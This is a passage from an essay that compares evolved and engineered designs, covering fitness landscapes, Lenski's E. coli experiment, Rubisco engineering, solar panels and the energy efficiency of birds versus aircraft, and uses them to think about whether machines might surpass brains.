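"Easily navigable" is therefore a fair description of this piece of DHFR, but not of fitness landscapes in general. Papkou and colleagues had left open whether their result was typical. Li and Zhang's rule also has a weakness, which they partly concede, because it ranks peaks without considering how much higher one is than another. In DHFR the top peaks are far higher than the rest, but elsewhere a peak just inside the top 14% may hardly differ from one just outside it.

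### Genetic switches with thousands of peaks

The Zurich laboratory behind the DHFR map has also mapped short DNA sequences that work as switches. In *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape*, Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2024) studied the sequence where the protein TetR attaches. When TetR is attached, it turns off a nearby gene, which in nature makes a pump that expels the antibiotic tetracycline. The team varied eight letters of the sequence and placed it next to a gene for a green fluorescent protein, so that a stronger switch made the cell dimmer. The resulting landscape of 17,765 sequences had 2,092 peaks.

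A peak counted as high only if it turned the gene off more strongly than the natural sequence does. Only 58 peaks qualified, and about 20% of simulated populations reached one. The routes were also less direct than in DHFR. From a typical starting sequence, the shortest upward path to a high peak took 7.5 mutations, although the two sequences differed by only 5.4 letters, so about two extra mutations were needed to get around valleys. In DHFR the average detour was less than one mutation (6.65 mutations for 6.06 differing letters).

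In *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2026) used the same method and definition for CRP, Fis and IHF, three proteins that each control many genes. Each landscape had about as many peaks as a random shuffle of its values, but populations reached high peaks nearly three times as often as they did on the shuffled versions.

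| Landscape | What counts as a high peak | Share of all peaks | Simulated populations that reach one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHFR, Papkou and colleagues | Aspartate or glutamate at position 27 | 14% | 76.5% |
| DHFR with all measured genotypes, Li and Zhang | Highest 14% of peaks | 14% | 69.1% |
| TetR | Stronger than the natural sequence | 3% | 20% |
| CRP | Stronger than the natural sequence | 3% | 10% |
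| Fis | Stronger than the natural sequence | 7% | 15% |
| IHF | Stronger than the natural sequence | 8% | 13% |

The percentages in the last column are not directly comparable because the definitions of a high peak differ. Under Li and Zhang's rule, TetR would have about 290 high peaks instead of 58, and its 20% could only rise. If every DHFR peak better than the natural gene counted as high, there would be 106 high peaks, and the 76.5% could only rise too. So the definitions explain some of the gap between DHFR and the switches, but probably not all of it. The order changes again if we adjust for how rare high peaks are. TetR populations reach them about seven times as often as expected from their share of all peaks, and DHFR populations about five times as often.

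Populations that miss a high peak can also fall short by very different amounts. On a scale where the strongest measured sequence scores 1, the natural sequence scores 0.97 for Fis, 0.95 for IHF and 0.71 for CRP. An IHF population that stops at 0.94 counts as a failure although it is only 6% below the maximum, while a CRP population that fails is at least 29% below. The shares in the table don't measure the average shortfall.

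Gaps in the data probably make the switches look more rugged than they are. Each TetR sequence has 24 neighbours, but the team reliably measured only about a third of them on average. A sequence whose only better neighbour is missing looks like a peak. The measurements are also noisy, and when the team allowed for this, the share of TetR populations that reached a high peak rose to between 25% and 37%.

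The strongest switch may not be the best one for the bacterium. A very tight TetR switch might respond too slowly when tetracycline arrives, which could explain why bacteria do not use the strongest sequences. In that case, the natural sequence would be a compromise between strength and speed, and its distance from the highest peak would not show that evolution got stuck.

### Lenski's long-term experiment

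Maps of eight or nine letters cannot show whether a whole organism ever runs out of improvements, but Lenski's experiment comes closer. He started it in 1988 and led it through 75,000 generations, according to Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025). Barrick (2025) reports in *Return of the coli* that the bacteria are back in Michigan after 7,000 generations in Texas.

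Twelve populations of *E. coli*, all descended from the same ancestor, live in separate flasks with a small amount of glucose. Every day, a researcher moves 1% of each culture into fresh liquid, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, or about 6.6 generations, before the glucose runs out. Every 500 generations, the team freezes a sample that can be revived later. To measure fitness, the researchers grow evolved bacteria together with the ancestor and divide the evolved bacteria's growth rate by the ancestor's. A fitness of 1.5 means that the evolved bacteria grow 50% faster than the ancestor when the two compete.

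Fitness rose quickly at first and then ever more slowly, as it would if the populations were nearing a peak. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, tested this with two formulas that some of them had fitted to the first 50,000 generations. In both, *w* is average fitness and *t* is the number of generations:

Curve with a ceiling: *w* = 1 + 0.7007*t* / (*t* + 4431)

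Power law: *w* = (1 + 0.00515*t*)^0.095

The first curve never rises above 1.7007. The second has no upper limit, but its rise becomes very slow, and it reaches 2 only after about 286,000 generations, which would take the laboratory almost 120 years.

To see which formula predicted better, the team ran more than 1,100 new competitions with bacteria from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. They used nine of the populations because their method no longer worked on the other three. The ceiling formula predicted a gain of 1.3% between generations 40,000 and 60,000, and the power law predicted 3.9%. The actual gain was 5.1%, and all nine populations improved.

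This is good evidence that the populations were not on a peak, where a large population in an unchanging environment should stop improving, apart from rare escapes by double mutation. Conditions in the flasks stay nearly constant, so a moving peak is unlikely to explain the gains. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) reanalysed the competition data with fitness measured per day's growth instead of per generation. The long-term trend was the same, although the ranking of the populations changed.

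We can infer less about the landscape from the curve. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) showed that very different models, including some in which mutations do not interact, can produce the same slowing rise in fitness. No finite experiment can rule out a ceiling that the populations have yet to reach. They might be on one of Kaznatcheev's hard landscapes, but the curve would look much the same during a long climb on an ordinary landscape.

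One population, called Ara+1, does look partly stuck. It had the lowest fitness of the nine at generation 40,000, and less fit populations usually have more room to improve. Yet it gained only 2.5% over the next 20,000 generations, the smallest gain of all. Lenski and colleagues suspect that pieces of DNA that copy themselves around the genome led it into a poor region of the landscape, though they call this conjecture.

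Higher fitness here means outcompeting other bacteria in a shared flask. *The stagnation paradox* points out that a fitter strain does not necessarily grow better by itself, and that the evolved populations produce fewer cells than the ancestor when grown alone. An engineer who wanted as many bacteria as possible from each gram of glucose might prefer the ancestor.

If brains evolve at all like these bacteria, they may still have room to improve, but they would do so too slowly to matter much on human timescales. The 20,000 generations in which the bacteria gained 5.1% would take people about 500,000 years.

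### The population that learned to eat citrate

The liquid in the flasks also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. None of the twelve populations used it for about 15 years, until weak citrate users appeared in one at around generation 31,000. By generation 33,000 stronger ones had evolved, and the population grew several-fold. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues noted in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (2018) that the other eleven populations had still not evolved this ability after 30 years.

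The bacteria already had a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene was inactive when oxygen was present. A DNA rearrangement switched it on. To find out whether this was a lucky mutation that could have come at any time, researchers revived frozen ancestors and let them evolve again. These replays showed that the new ability depended on the population's earlier history.

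*Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* describes what seems to have made it possible for the bacteria to evolve citrate use. Early on, some of them had adapted to feed on acetate, a waste product of their neighbours, and this changed their metabolism. Taking in citrate was harmful before the change but slightly beneficial after it, which is an example of sign epistasis in a living population. The timing also helped, because mutations with large benefits had become rare by generation 31,000, so the weak citrate users survived long enough to improve. Earlier, bacteria carrying such mutations would probably have crowded them out.

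*Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* disputes that the ability is so hard to evolve. It reports that when *E. coli* were grown with citrate as the only source of carbon, citrate users appeared within 12 to 100 generations. Their mutations were of the same type as the one in Lenski's flask.

Both findings can be right. The mutation is not especially rare, but where glucose is available it brings little benefit until other changes are in place. Selection therefore did little to favour the first step in Lenski's flasks, even though the later steps led to a much larger population.

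This is some of the clearest laboratory evidence for step 2 of the argument from evolution's limits. Eleven populations made small improvements in their use of glucose for tens of thousands of generations without using citrate, a plentiful food. It also gives some support to step 4. The critics knew what they wanted and changed the conditions so that every step towards it gave the bacteria an advantage. Ordinary mutation and selection, rather than direct design, then produced citrate users within weeks.

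### From nine letters to a brain

The gene for DHFR has about 480 letters, so a complete map of it would include 4^480 genotypes, or roughly 10^289. No laboratory could measure that many, and a brain depends on thousands of genes. Even the nine-letter map holds for only one set of conditions. Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to ‘Peak’ Fitness* points out that a different dose of the antibiotic or a higher temperature would give a different landscape. Li, Majic and Westmann (2026) urge similar caution about all such maps in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*.

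It is hard even to tell in which direction the small maps mislead. Li and Zhang note that peaks out of reach on a small landscape often become reachable when many more letters can vary. Large animals' small populations may not be a handicap either. Westmann and colleagues simulated populations of only 100 bacteria on the CRP, Fis and IHF landscapes, and 18% to 21% of these populations reached a high peak. Because of drift, this was a higher share than among large populations.

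The genetic switches of animals may also be easier to improve than those of bacteria. Animals, plants and fungi are eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, and eukaryotic switches seem to have much smoother landscapes than bacterial ones. Reciprocal sign epistasis, which creates valleys, affects about 4.5% of mutation pairs in the eukaryotic switches that biologists have studied, compared with 30% in TetR. However, most of those studies measured how tightly proteins stick to DNA in a test tube, not what happens in a living animal.

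Mutations may disrupt the growth of an embryo much more easily. In fruit flies, changing a single DNA letter in some genetic switches can alter both how strongly a gene works and where in the body it is active. Li, Majic and Westmann think the gene networks that build bodies could be highly constrained, but say that biologists need more evidence. A map for the brain like the one for DHFR would require breeding animals with every combination of the chosen mutations, raising them to adulthood and counting their offspring.

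## Photosynthesis and solar panels

Biologists can't map every version of a large gene, but they know the enzyme rubisco well enough to estimate how much room evolution left for improvement. Rubisco captures the carbon dioxide (CO₂) that plants and algae use to grow. Engineers have tried to improve the enzyme and the chemistry around it, and they have also used silicon to collect sunlight without plants. Comparing these approaches helps distinguish the gains made by improving an evolved design from those made by changing its material.

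### A slow enzyme that also reacts with oxygen

The enzyme rubisco joins CO₂ to a five-carbon sugar, and the result splits into two three-carbon molecules that the plant uses to grow. Each active site, the part where the reaction happens, does this only a few times a second. *Rubisco is slow across the tree of life* (De Pins, Malbranke and colleagues, 2025) combined more than 250 new measurements with earlier ones and found a median of 7 reactions per second at 30 °C. Other enzymes at the centre of metabolism typically carry out 20 to 80.

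*Revisiting tradeoffs between rubisco kinetic parameters* (Flamholz, 2019) points out that Rubisco's top speed is about average for enzymes in general. It is still slow for an enzyme on which nearly all food depends. Plants compensate by making a lot of Rubisco, which accounts for 20 to 50% of the soluble protein in their leaves.

The same active site also reacts with oxygen, producing a compound that the plant has to break down because it and the glycolate formed from it are toxic. This process, photorespiration, recovers three of every four carbon atoms, releases the fourth as CO₂ and uses energy. In crops such as wheat, rice and soybeans, it cuts the efficiency of turning light into plant matter by 20 to 50%, and the losses are largest in hot, dry places.

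Rubisco first appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, when the air contained more than 10% CO₂ and less than one part per million of oxygen, so its side reaction with oxygen would have done almost no harm. Photosynthesis later added large amounts of oxygen to the air, and CO₂ fell to about 0.03% before industry began to raise it again.

### Is Rubisco already nearly optimal?

Tcherkez, Andrews and Farquhar argued in *Despite slow catalysis and confused substrate specificity* (2006) that Rubisco's slowness and its tendency to react with oxygen instead of CO₂ have the same cause. CO₂ is a small molecule with few features for an enzyme to bind, so Rubisco can't select it before the reaction starts. It can favour CO₂ over oxygen only in the transition state, the brief arrangement of atoms partway through the reaction. This arrangement differs most between the CO₂ and oxygen reactions when it already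 closely resembles the product. But an active site that fits such an arrangement also binds the product tightly, which delays the next step, so a more accurate Rubisco is slower. They concluded that all Rubiscos may be nearly perfectly adapted to the gases and temperatures in their cells.

The evidence for this trade-off came from only about 20 organisms. In *Revisiting Trade-offs between Rubisco Kinetic Parameters*, Flamholz, Prywes and colleagues (2019) collected data from about 300 and found a much weaker link between speed and accuracy. They still thought that chemistry tightly constrains the enzyme, because more than 95% of the speeds lay between 1 and 10 reactions per second and accuracy varied by only 30% among Rubiscos of the type that plants have. They suggested a different limit, in which any change that makes CO₂ react faster makes oxygen react faster by the same factor.

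Shared ancestry further weakens the case for a trade-off. Two related plants may have similar Rubiscos because they inherited them, so they aren't independent evidence. After allowing for this, *Rubisco Adaptation Is More Limited by Phylogenetic Constraint Than by Catalytic Trade-off* (2021) found that the strongest remaining trade-off was between speed and affinity for CO₂ (how well the enzyme works when CO₂ is scarce). Variation in one explained only 21 to 37% of the variation in the other. A follow-up, *Rubisco is evolving for improved catalytic efficiency and CO2 assimilation in plants* (2024), reports that the gene for Rubisco's main part has evolved more slowly than over 98% of other sequences. If Rubisco is still improving, as the title states, it is short of its optimum because selection has been slow, and it need not be stuck at a poor local optimum.

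A long search has found no very fast natural Rubisco. De Pins and colleagues sampled the diversity of about 68,000 known sequences, looked more closely at the fastest groups, and found none that clearly exceeded 30 reactions per second. Their test underestimates speed, so they multiplied the results by 2.1. Because that factor is uncertain, the true ceiling could be anywhere from about 24 to 40 reactions per second. Most of the fast enzymes come from bacteria that live with little oxygen or concentrate CO₂ around their Rubisco, as a trade-off between speed and affinity for CO₂ would predict. But some Rubiscos from oxygen-free environments are slow, perhaps because the organisms had little need for speed.

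A mutation map gives the most direct test of whether a Rubisco is on a local peak. In *A map of the rubisco biochemical landscape* (2025), Prywes, Phillips and colleagues tested 8,760 of the 8,835 possible single amino-acid changes to a bacterial Rubisco, using *E. coli* that could grow only if the enzyme worked. About 72% of the changes were harmful. Fewer than 0.14%, or about a dozen, seemed to help, but none of the 11 apparently improved versions that the team tested was faster. The cells had probably just made more of the enzyme. This Rubisco therefore seems to be at or very near a local peak for speed. A few changes improved its affinity for CO₂ about threefold, but the two that the team examined closely slowed the enzyme roughly in proportion.

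### Rubiscos improved in the laboratory

A faster Rubisco can still be worse for a plant. In a simple model, each active site works at a rate of

*k* × *C* / (*C* + *K*),

where *k* is its top speed, *C* is the concentration of CO₂, and *K* is the concentration at which it reaches half its top speed. When CO₂ is scarce, the rate is roughly proportional to *k*/*K*, so a high *k* is useless if *K* rises more.

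*Photorespiratory Engineering from an Evolutionary Perspective* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that ran into this problem. Researchers replaced tobacco's Rubisco with a bacterial one that has twice the top speed but about eight times lower affinity for CO₂. Its *k*/*K*, which determines its speed when CO₂ is scarce, is therefore about a quarter of the tobacco enzyme's. The modified plants also made only 40% as much Rubisco, which would reduce their total rate of carbon fixation in scarce CO₂ to about a tenth of normal. To live by photosynthesis, they needed air with 1% CO₂, more than twenty times the normal level.

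Researchers have had more success with small changes. McDonald, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning–assisted directed evolution of plant Rubisco*, used an AI model trained on 12 million predicted protein structures to choose 49 places in tobacco's Rubisco where a change might work. They made about 400 variants and tested them in competing *E. coli* that depended on Rubisco. The best variant, with one amino acid changed, had a 29% higher top speed and a 43% higher *k*/*K* in air. These figures imply that its *K* fell by about 10% (1.29/1.43 ≈ 0.90), so both speed and affinity improved.

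No known Rubisco from a vascular plant, the group that includes all major crops, has this change. At least on these two measures, the natural tobacco enzyme was not at a local optimum. Evolution may have been slow to produce the change, or the change may have a drawback that doesn't show up in a test tube. McDonald and colleagues showed that improved variants assemble properly in leaf cells, but have yet to grow a crop with them. A version combining the five most successful changes did slightly worse than the version with the best single change, and versions with ten or twenty changes failed completely.

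The gain is also small compared with the natural range. The figures in the table below come from de Pins and colleagues, except the second, which is the value for a typical plant enzyme with the 29% gain applied.

| Enzyme | Reactions per second at each active site |
|---|---|
| Typical Rubisco of plants and algae | 4 to 6 |
| The same with a 29% gain, starting from 5 | about 6.5 |
| Median of all measured Rubiscos | 7 |
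| Fastest natural Rubiscos | about 30 |
| Reconstructed ancestor of a fast bacterial group | 33 |
| Other central enzymes | 20 to 80 |

Other projects start from bacterial enzymes. Huang and colleagues describe two changes, based on the Rubisco of red algae, that raised a bacterial Rubisco's speed by 60% and its accuracy by 7%. Tobacco that relied on the improved enzyme grew up to twice as much as tobacco with the unmodified bacterial one, which is easier to outgrow than ordinary tobacco. Hoffmann, Knave and colleagues (2026), in *The fitness landscape of a form II rubisco in a photosynthetic bacterium*, screened 15,000 variants of another bacterial Rubisco to guide efforts to make it more tolerant of oxygen. Lambert, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence-based generative AI design of versatile tryptophan synthases*, went beyond editing natural enzymes and used generative AI to design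 enzymes that make an amino acid.

Kell and Roberts (2026), in *How far can you go*, expect that far better enzymes exist than any we know. A protein of 300 amino acids has 5,700 single mutants and about 16 million double mutants, but 20^300 possible sequences. Evolution has sampled only a tiny, local part of them. This argument is statistical and concerns proteins in general. If the difficulty of binding CO₂ limits Rubisco, searching more sequences may not help much, because every enzyme that uses the same reaction would face the same difficulty.

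A different reaction might avoid the problem. Plants already have another enzyme that captures CO₂, PEP carboxylase, and oxygen doesn't interfere with it. But it can't simply replace Rubisco, because it makes a different product and the rest of the chemistry would have to change too. If plants are stuck at a poor local optimum, the cause may be the whole cycle of reactions rather than Rubisco itself.

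### A shorter route for photorespiration

Engineers can also leave Rubisco alone and make its mistakes cheaper. The toxic glycolate normally leaves the chloroplast, the compartment where photosynthesis happens, and passes through two other compartments before the plant recovers part of it. South, Cavanagh and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic glycolate metabolism pathways stimulate crop growth and productivity in the field*, gave tobacco three alternative pathways that break it down inside the chloroplast:

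- Five genes from *E. coli* raised dry weight by 13% in the greenhouse.
- Two plant genes, plus a bacterial gene to remove the hydrogen peroxide they produce, made no significant difference there.
- An algal gene and a pumpkin gene, which together produce no hydrogen peroxide, raised dry weight by 18%.

The team then suppressed the transporter that carries glycolate out of the chloroplast, so more glycolate took the new route. In plants with the third pathway, this increased the greenhouse gain to 24%. In the field, these plants outweighed ordinary tobacco by 20% in 2016 and 24% in 2017. The pathway releases CO₂ beside Rubisco, which can capture it again. Daily CO₂ uptake rose by only 5 to 8%, but the extra leaves that grew early in the season captured more light later.

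The experiments also show how an evolved design can be hard to improve one step at a time. Suppressing the transporter by itself harms the plant, but suppressing it after adding the algal and pumpkin genes helps, which is an example of sign epistasis. Evolution could still reach this combination by adding the genes first. The second pathway would be harder to evolve. One of its enzymes, glycolate oxidase, produces hydrogen peroxide, which damages the chloroplast if the enzyme works there alone. In an earlier experiment, plants grew more when they had this enzyme together with the pathway's other two. A plant could avoid the damage by first gaining the enzyme that removes hydrogen peroxide, but selection would be unlikely to favour that step. Engineers added all three enzymes at once, which is an example of step 4 in the argument from evolution's limits.

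Results in food crops are mixed. According to *Photosynthesis in a Changing Global Climate* (2020), related changes increased seed yield in the oil crop *Camelina* and tuber yield in potatoes in greenhouse and growth-chamber trials. Huang and colleagues report that one bypass in rice increased leaf growth but reduced the share of flowers that set seed. A later modification that helped the grains take up more sugar eased the problem. Another rice bypass increased yield without this drawback. Huang and colleagues reviewed five engineering projects, including these two, and judged that stable performance under farming conditions was still unproven in all five.

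Photorespiration may also be less wasteful than it looks. It gives the plant a safe outlet for excess energy when the light suddenly brightens, and it is closely tied to how plants use nitrogen and sulphur. Bostrom and Sandberg's question of why we have not already evolved to be that way also applies to tobacco.

Evolution has produced its own solution to the oxygen problem several times. Maize and other "C4" plants concentrate CO₂ around Rubisco, while wheat, rice and other "C3" plants don't. *Bio-Inspired Electricity Storage Alternatives to Support Massive Demand-Side Energy Generation* (2021) gives the best efficiencies seen in the field as 3.4% of sunlight for C4 plants and 2.4% for C3 plants. By this rough measure, C4 plants are about 40% more efficient, which is a larger improvement than the average gain in South's fields. The C4 improvement also required changes to leaf anatomy, which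 engineers have found hard to copy.

### A square metre of crop and a square metre of panel

Most of the sunlight that falls on a field never becomes plant matter. According to *Here comes the sun* (2022), plants can use only about half of the energy in sunlight, and at most about 5% can end up in plant matter after reflection, heat, photorespiration and the plant's own respiration. *Photosynthesis at the forefront of a sustainable life* (2014), which draws on a 2011 comparison by Blankenship and colleagues, gives a similar ceiling of 4.5% for algal fuels and reports that harvests rarely reach 1% over a year. *Solar spectral management for natural photosynthesis* (2022) puts the ceiling at about 12%, possibly because it counts fewer losses, but also gives about 1% as normal in practice.

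Some steps of photosynthesis are much more efficient than the process as a whole. More than 90% of the light energy that a plant's pigments absorb reaches the point where it separates electric charges. *Thermodynamics of primary photosynthesis* (2013) calculates that turning absorbed red light into sugar and oxygen should be close to 35% efficient, which matches what researchers observe. It concludes that evolution may be difficult to improve on here. The large losses come from light that plants can't use and from later steps in the process.

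For panels, *Light Harvesting Proteins for Solar Fuel Generation in Bioengineered Photoelectrochemical Cells* (2014) assumes an efficiency of 15%. But panels make electricity, while plants store energy in chemical form. A fair comparison has to include the cost of turning the electricity into fuel, for example by splitting water to make hydrogen. Suppose that this step keeps 70% of the energy, and that each square metre receives 1,500 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of sunlight a year:

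| System | Share of sunlight | kWh per square metre per year |
|---|---|---|
| Typical harvest, at best | 1% | 15 |
| Best C3 field result, if it lasted all year | 2.4% | 36 |
| Best C4 field result, if it lasted all year | 3.4% | 51 |
| Theoretical limit for plants | 5% | 75 |
| Panel, as electricity | 15% | 225 |
| Panel, as hydrogen | 10.5% | 158 |
| Panel, as hydrogen, if panels cover half the ground | 5.3% | 79 |

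The panel produces 15 times as much energy as a good ordinary harvest, or about 10 times as much after conversion to hydrogen. If we also count the gaps between rows of panels, the ratio falls to about five, and the system's output is only just above the theoretical limit for plants. No field comes near that limit over a whole year. The panel figures are conservative because many panels now convert more than 20% of sunlight, which would raise all three ratios by at least a third.

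The comparison still favours panels in one respect, because turning hydrogen into food such as sugar or protein would lose more energy. Turning harvested plants into liquid fuel would also lose energy, so the size of the lead depends on what people want the energy for.

### What the leaf does that the panel doesn't

A leaf builds itself from air, water and a few minerals, repairs itself, and belongs to a plant that makes seeds. A solar panel can't repair itself, and making one takes mines, furnaces and a factory. The energy used in manufacture doesn't change the result much. If making a panel took two years' worth of its output and it lasted 25 years, its net output would fall by 8%. The panel's dependence on industry is harder to quantify. Modern crops partly depend on industry too, since their high yields rely on fertiliser, pesticides and machines, but wild plants don't.

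Plants have spread across the planet without any of this support. *Electrical energy storage with engineered biological systems* (2019) estimates that photosynthesis captures about 130 terawatts on average, around 6.5 times all the energy people use. Natural selection never favoured capturing more energy per square metre for its own sake, and a plant may leave more offspring by spending energy on roots, defences or growing taller than its neighbours.

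### A new material and a narrower job

Attempts to improve photosynthesis itself have so far increased Rubisco's speed by 29% and tobacco's weight by about 24%. Solar panels are about ten times as efficient as photosynthesis, even after their output is converted to fuel, because they use a material that no plant can grow and do almost none of the other things a leaf has to do. Of the four reasons why an evolved design may fall short, this comparison mostly supports limited materials and different purposes. The evidence that photosynthesis is stuck at a low local optimum is weaker, and Rubisco may already be close to the limit of what its chemistry allows.

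If intelligence is similar to energy capture, machines could overtake even a well-designed brain by using another material, such as silicon. We should then expect the largest gains on tasks that engineers can define narrowly and measure easily, as they can with energy.

Solar panels may be an imperfect comparison for general intelligence. A panel can skip most of what a leaf does because its buyers want only electricity. A machine that replaces human thinkers has to do much of what they do, including the parts nobody knows how to measure. A closer parallel would be a factory that makes food from sunlight and air. Engineers are working on this, for example with microbes that run on electricity, but plants still supply nearly all the world's food, directly or through the animals that eat them.

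## Birds and aircraft

Aircraft are the usual example of engineers outdoing evolution, and they clearly outperform birds on several measures. A Boeing 747 cruises at about 560 miles per hour, compared with 30 to 55 for an albatross. Fully loaded, the 747 weighs 363 tonnes, about 45,000 times as much as the bird, and it can carry about 400 people. These figures come from Life Itself's *Planes II*, a web edition of a chapter by the physicist David MacKay. Airliners cruise at around 30,000 feet, higher than nearly all birds fly, and the unmanned, solar-powered Zephyr has climbed above 60,000 feet.

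Birds keep other advantages. A pigeon can turn sharply between trees, land on a branch and take off from it again. Helicopters and drones can do some of this manoeuvring. A pigeon also finds its own food, heals small injuries, replaces worn feathers and reproduces, which no aircraft does.

The difference shows on long journeys. Some wandering albatrosses travel more than 120,000 km in a year and feed themselves along the way. The longest flight of the Zephyr, an aircraft made by the Airbus subsidiary AALTO, lasted 67 days and ended on 28 April 2025, according to AALTO's *Zephyr sets world record for longest continuous flight* (2025). It ended because AALTO had to ditch the aircraft in the Indian Ocean. Aerospace America reports that this was the second prototype lost within three years, and that AALTO is aiming for 200 days.

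It is much harder to tell whether birds or aircraft use energy better.

### The AI Impacts study of flight energy

AI Impacts, which planned to compare evolved and engineered solutions to about thirty problems, published its results on flight in *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020). It measured distance per unit of energy, in metres per kilojoule (m/kJ), and the flier's mass times distance per unit of energy, in kilogram-metres per joule (kg·m/J). A score of 1 on the second measure means that one joule carries one kilogram through the air for one metre.

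Most of the scores come from simple arithmetic. In *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight* (2020), Ronny Fernandez divided the bird's average ground speed, 12 metres per second, by the energy its body uses in flight, about 50 joules per second, to get 240 m/kJ. Adult albatrosses weigh between 5.9 and 12.7 kg, so the second score is between 1.4 and 3.0 kg·m/J. For *Energy efficiency of Boeing 747-400* (2020), Fernandez started from the 10.77 kg of fuel the aircraft burns per kilometre on a medium-length flight. He didn't know its weight in flight, so he used its empty weight for the low estimate and its maximum take-off weight for the high one.

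The study now covers two animals and ten machines. The table shows the main results, using the middle of each range.

| Flier | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm, a model aircraft that crossed the Atlantic | 0.12 | 32 |
| Gossamer Albatross, a pedal-powered aircraft | 0.32 | 3.3 |
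| P-51 Mustang, a fighter | 0.38 | 0.083 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S (added in 2022) | 111.7 | 1,490 |

In 2020, before the Zephyr was on the list, animals led on both measures, and the group's announcement, *Flights of wonder*, summarized the result as "Evolution mostly won." In mass times distance per energy, the albatross was 2 to 8 times as efficient as the best machine, the 747. In distance per energy, the butterfly beat the best machine, the model aircraft, by a factor of 3,000 to 20,000.

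The Zephyr reversed the earlier result for mass times distance per unit of energy. In the 2022 version, AI Impacts estimated that the best machine scored about 50 times as high as the albatross on this measure. The butterfly still led on distance per unit of energy, but only by a factor of about 200.

AI Impacts called its results weak evidence about what either evolution or engineers could achieve. It chose the cases informally, and none of the animals or machines were optimised purely for either measure. It also wanted to include very small drones but found no data on them. A more basic problem is that adding one aircraft changed the result from a 2- to 8-fold lead for animals to a 50-fold lead for machines, which suggests that something is wrong with the figures.

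### One formula for birds and aircraft

We can check them using the physics of level flight. A flier stays up by pushing air downwards, and the air pushes back with a force called lift. At a steady height, lift equals the flier's weight, *mg*, where *m* is its mass and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². The air also resists the flier's forward motion with a force called drag, which the engine or muscles must match.

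The ratio of lift to drag, *L*/*D*, therefore determines how hard the flier has to push. With a ratio of 20, it needs a forward push of one-twentieth of its weight. The ratio is also the number of metres it can glide for each metre of height it loses.

Flying a distance *d* takes work equal to drag times distance, or *mgd* / (*L*/*D*). Engines and muscles turn only a fraction *η* of their fuel's energy into useful work, so the fuel has to supply 1/*η* times as much. Rearranging gives

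*m* × *d* / energy = (*L*/*D*) × *η* / *g*.

The left side is AI Impacts' second measure. The C21 Project's *A Simple Approach to the Energy Cost of Flying* gives the 747 a lift-to-drag ratio of 18 and an engine efficiency of 35%, so the measure is 18 × 0.35 / 9.8 = 0.64 kg·m/J. With MacKay's rounder figure of one-third for engine efficiency, it is 0.61, the midpoint of Fernandez's range. The match is this close partly by luck, since Fernandez had to guess the aircraft's mass. The C21 Project also compared the formula with a long-haul 747's fuel capacity and range, and found that it underestimated the energy needed by about 10%.

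The lift-to-drag ratio has a maximum because flying too slowly and flying too fast both waste energy. A slow flier meets less air each second and must push it down harder, while a fast one meets more resistance. MacKay showed that a flier uses the least energy per kilometre when it uses as much energy to stay up as to overcome air resistance. His model predicts a best speed of 540 miles per hour for the 747 and 32 miles per hour for an albatross, both close to their actual speeds.

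At that speed, the best shape has a slim, smooth body and long wings. The 747 has a smoother surface than the albatross, but its body is about five times as bulky for its wingspan because it has to hold passengers. The two have similar lift-to-drag ratios. MacKay lists 20 for an albatross, 18 for an early 747, 17 for an Airbus A320 and 12 for a common tern.

### What the albatross and the Zephyr get for free

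Neither the albatross's 2.2 nor the Zephyr's 111.7 can accurately measure how well the flier uses energy. With a lift-to-drag ratio of 20, an albatross of average weight needs about 55 watts of mechanical power to overcome drag at 12 metres per second. Its whole body uses only 50 watts, including what it needs to stay alive, so its flight muscles would have to be 110% efficient even if they received all of that energy.

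Albatrosses draw energy from the wind through a technique called dynamic soaring. Wind blows more slowly near the sea's surface than higher up, so an albatross climbs into the faster wind, turns, and swoops back down. It can gain airspeed each time it crosses between the layers. A wandering albatross can cover nearly 500 miles in a day with only an occasional flap, according to *Engineers identify key to albatross' marathon flight* (Chu, 2017). Albatrosses also use air moved by waves. *Differential impacts of wind and waves on albatross flight performance* (Maywar, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) found that North Pacific species meet higher swells than Southern Ocean species and probably draw more energy from them.

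AI Impacts deliberately left wind out of the score. It also chose to leave out the Zephyr's sunlight, and that omission had a far larger effect. *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) divides a journey of 56,000 km by about 38 megajoules, the energy held by the aircraft's 24 kg of lithium-ion battery cells. This counts only one full charge for the whole journey, but AALTO's *Solar-Powered Flight and Payload* explains that the battery recharges from the sun every day and powers the aircraft every night.

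The page also gives the duration of the Zephyr's 56,000 km flight as 26 days, but it took 64 days according to the U.S. Army's *APNT/Space CFT concludes high altitude experimentation* (2022). The 26-day figure was the previous record, which Airbus (2018) announced.

The score of 111.7 kg·m/J is far too high. Under the formula, it would require the lift-to-drag ratio times the efficiency to be about 1,100, but the best gliders have a lift-to-drag ratio of around 70. A Zephyr with a ratio of 1,100 could glide 20,000 km, halfway round the world, from 60,000 feet with its motors off.

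AI Impacts has not published a correction, but we can roughly correct the albatross figure by assuming that the bird flies in still air and its muscles supply all the power. MacKay assumed that birds' muscles are one-third efficient, which gives 20 × 0.33 / 9.8 = 0.68 kg·m/J. A more usual figure for muscle efficiency is 20 to 25%, which gives 0.4 to 0.5 kg·m/J.

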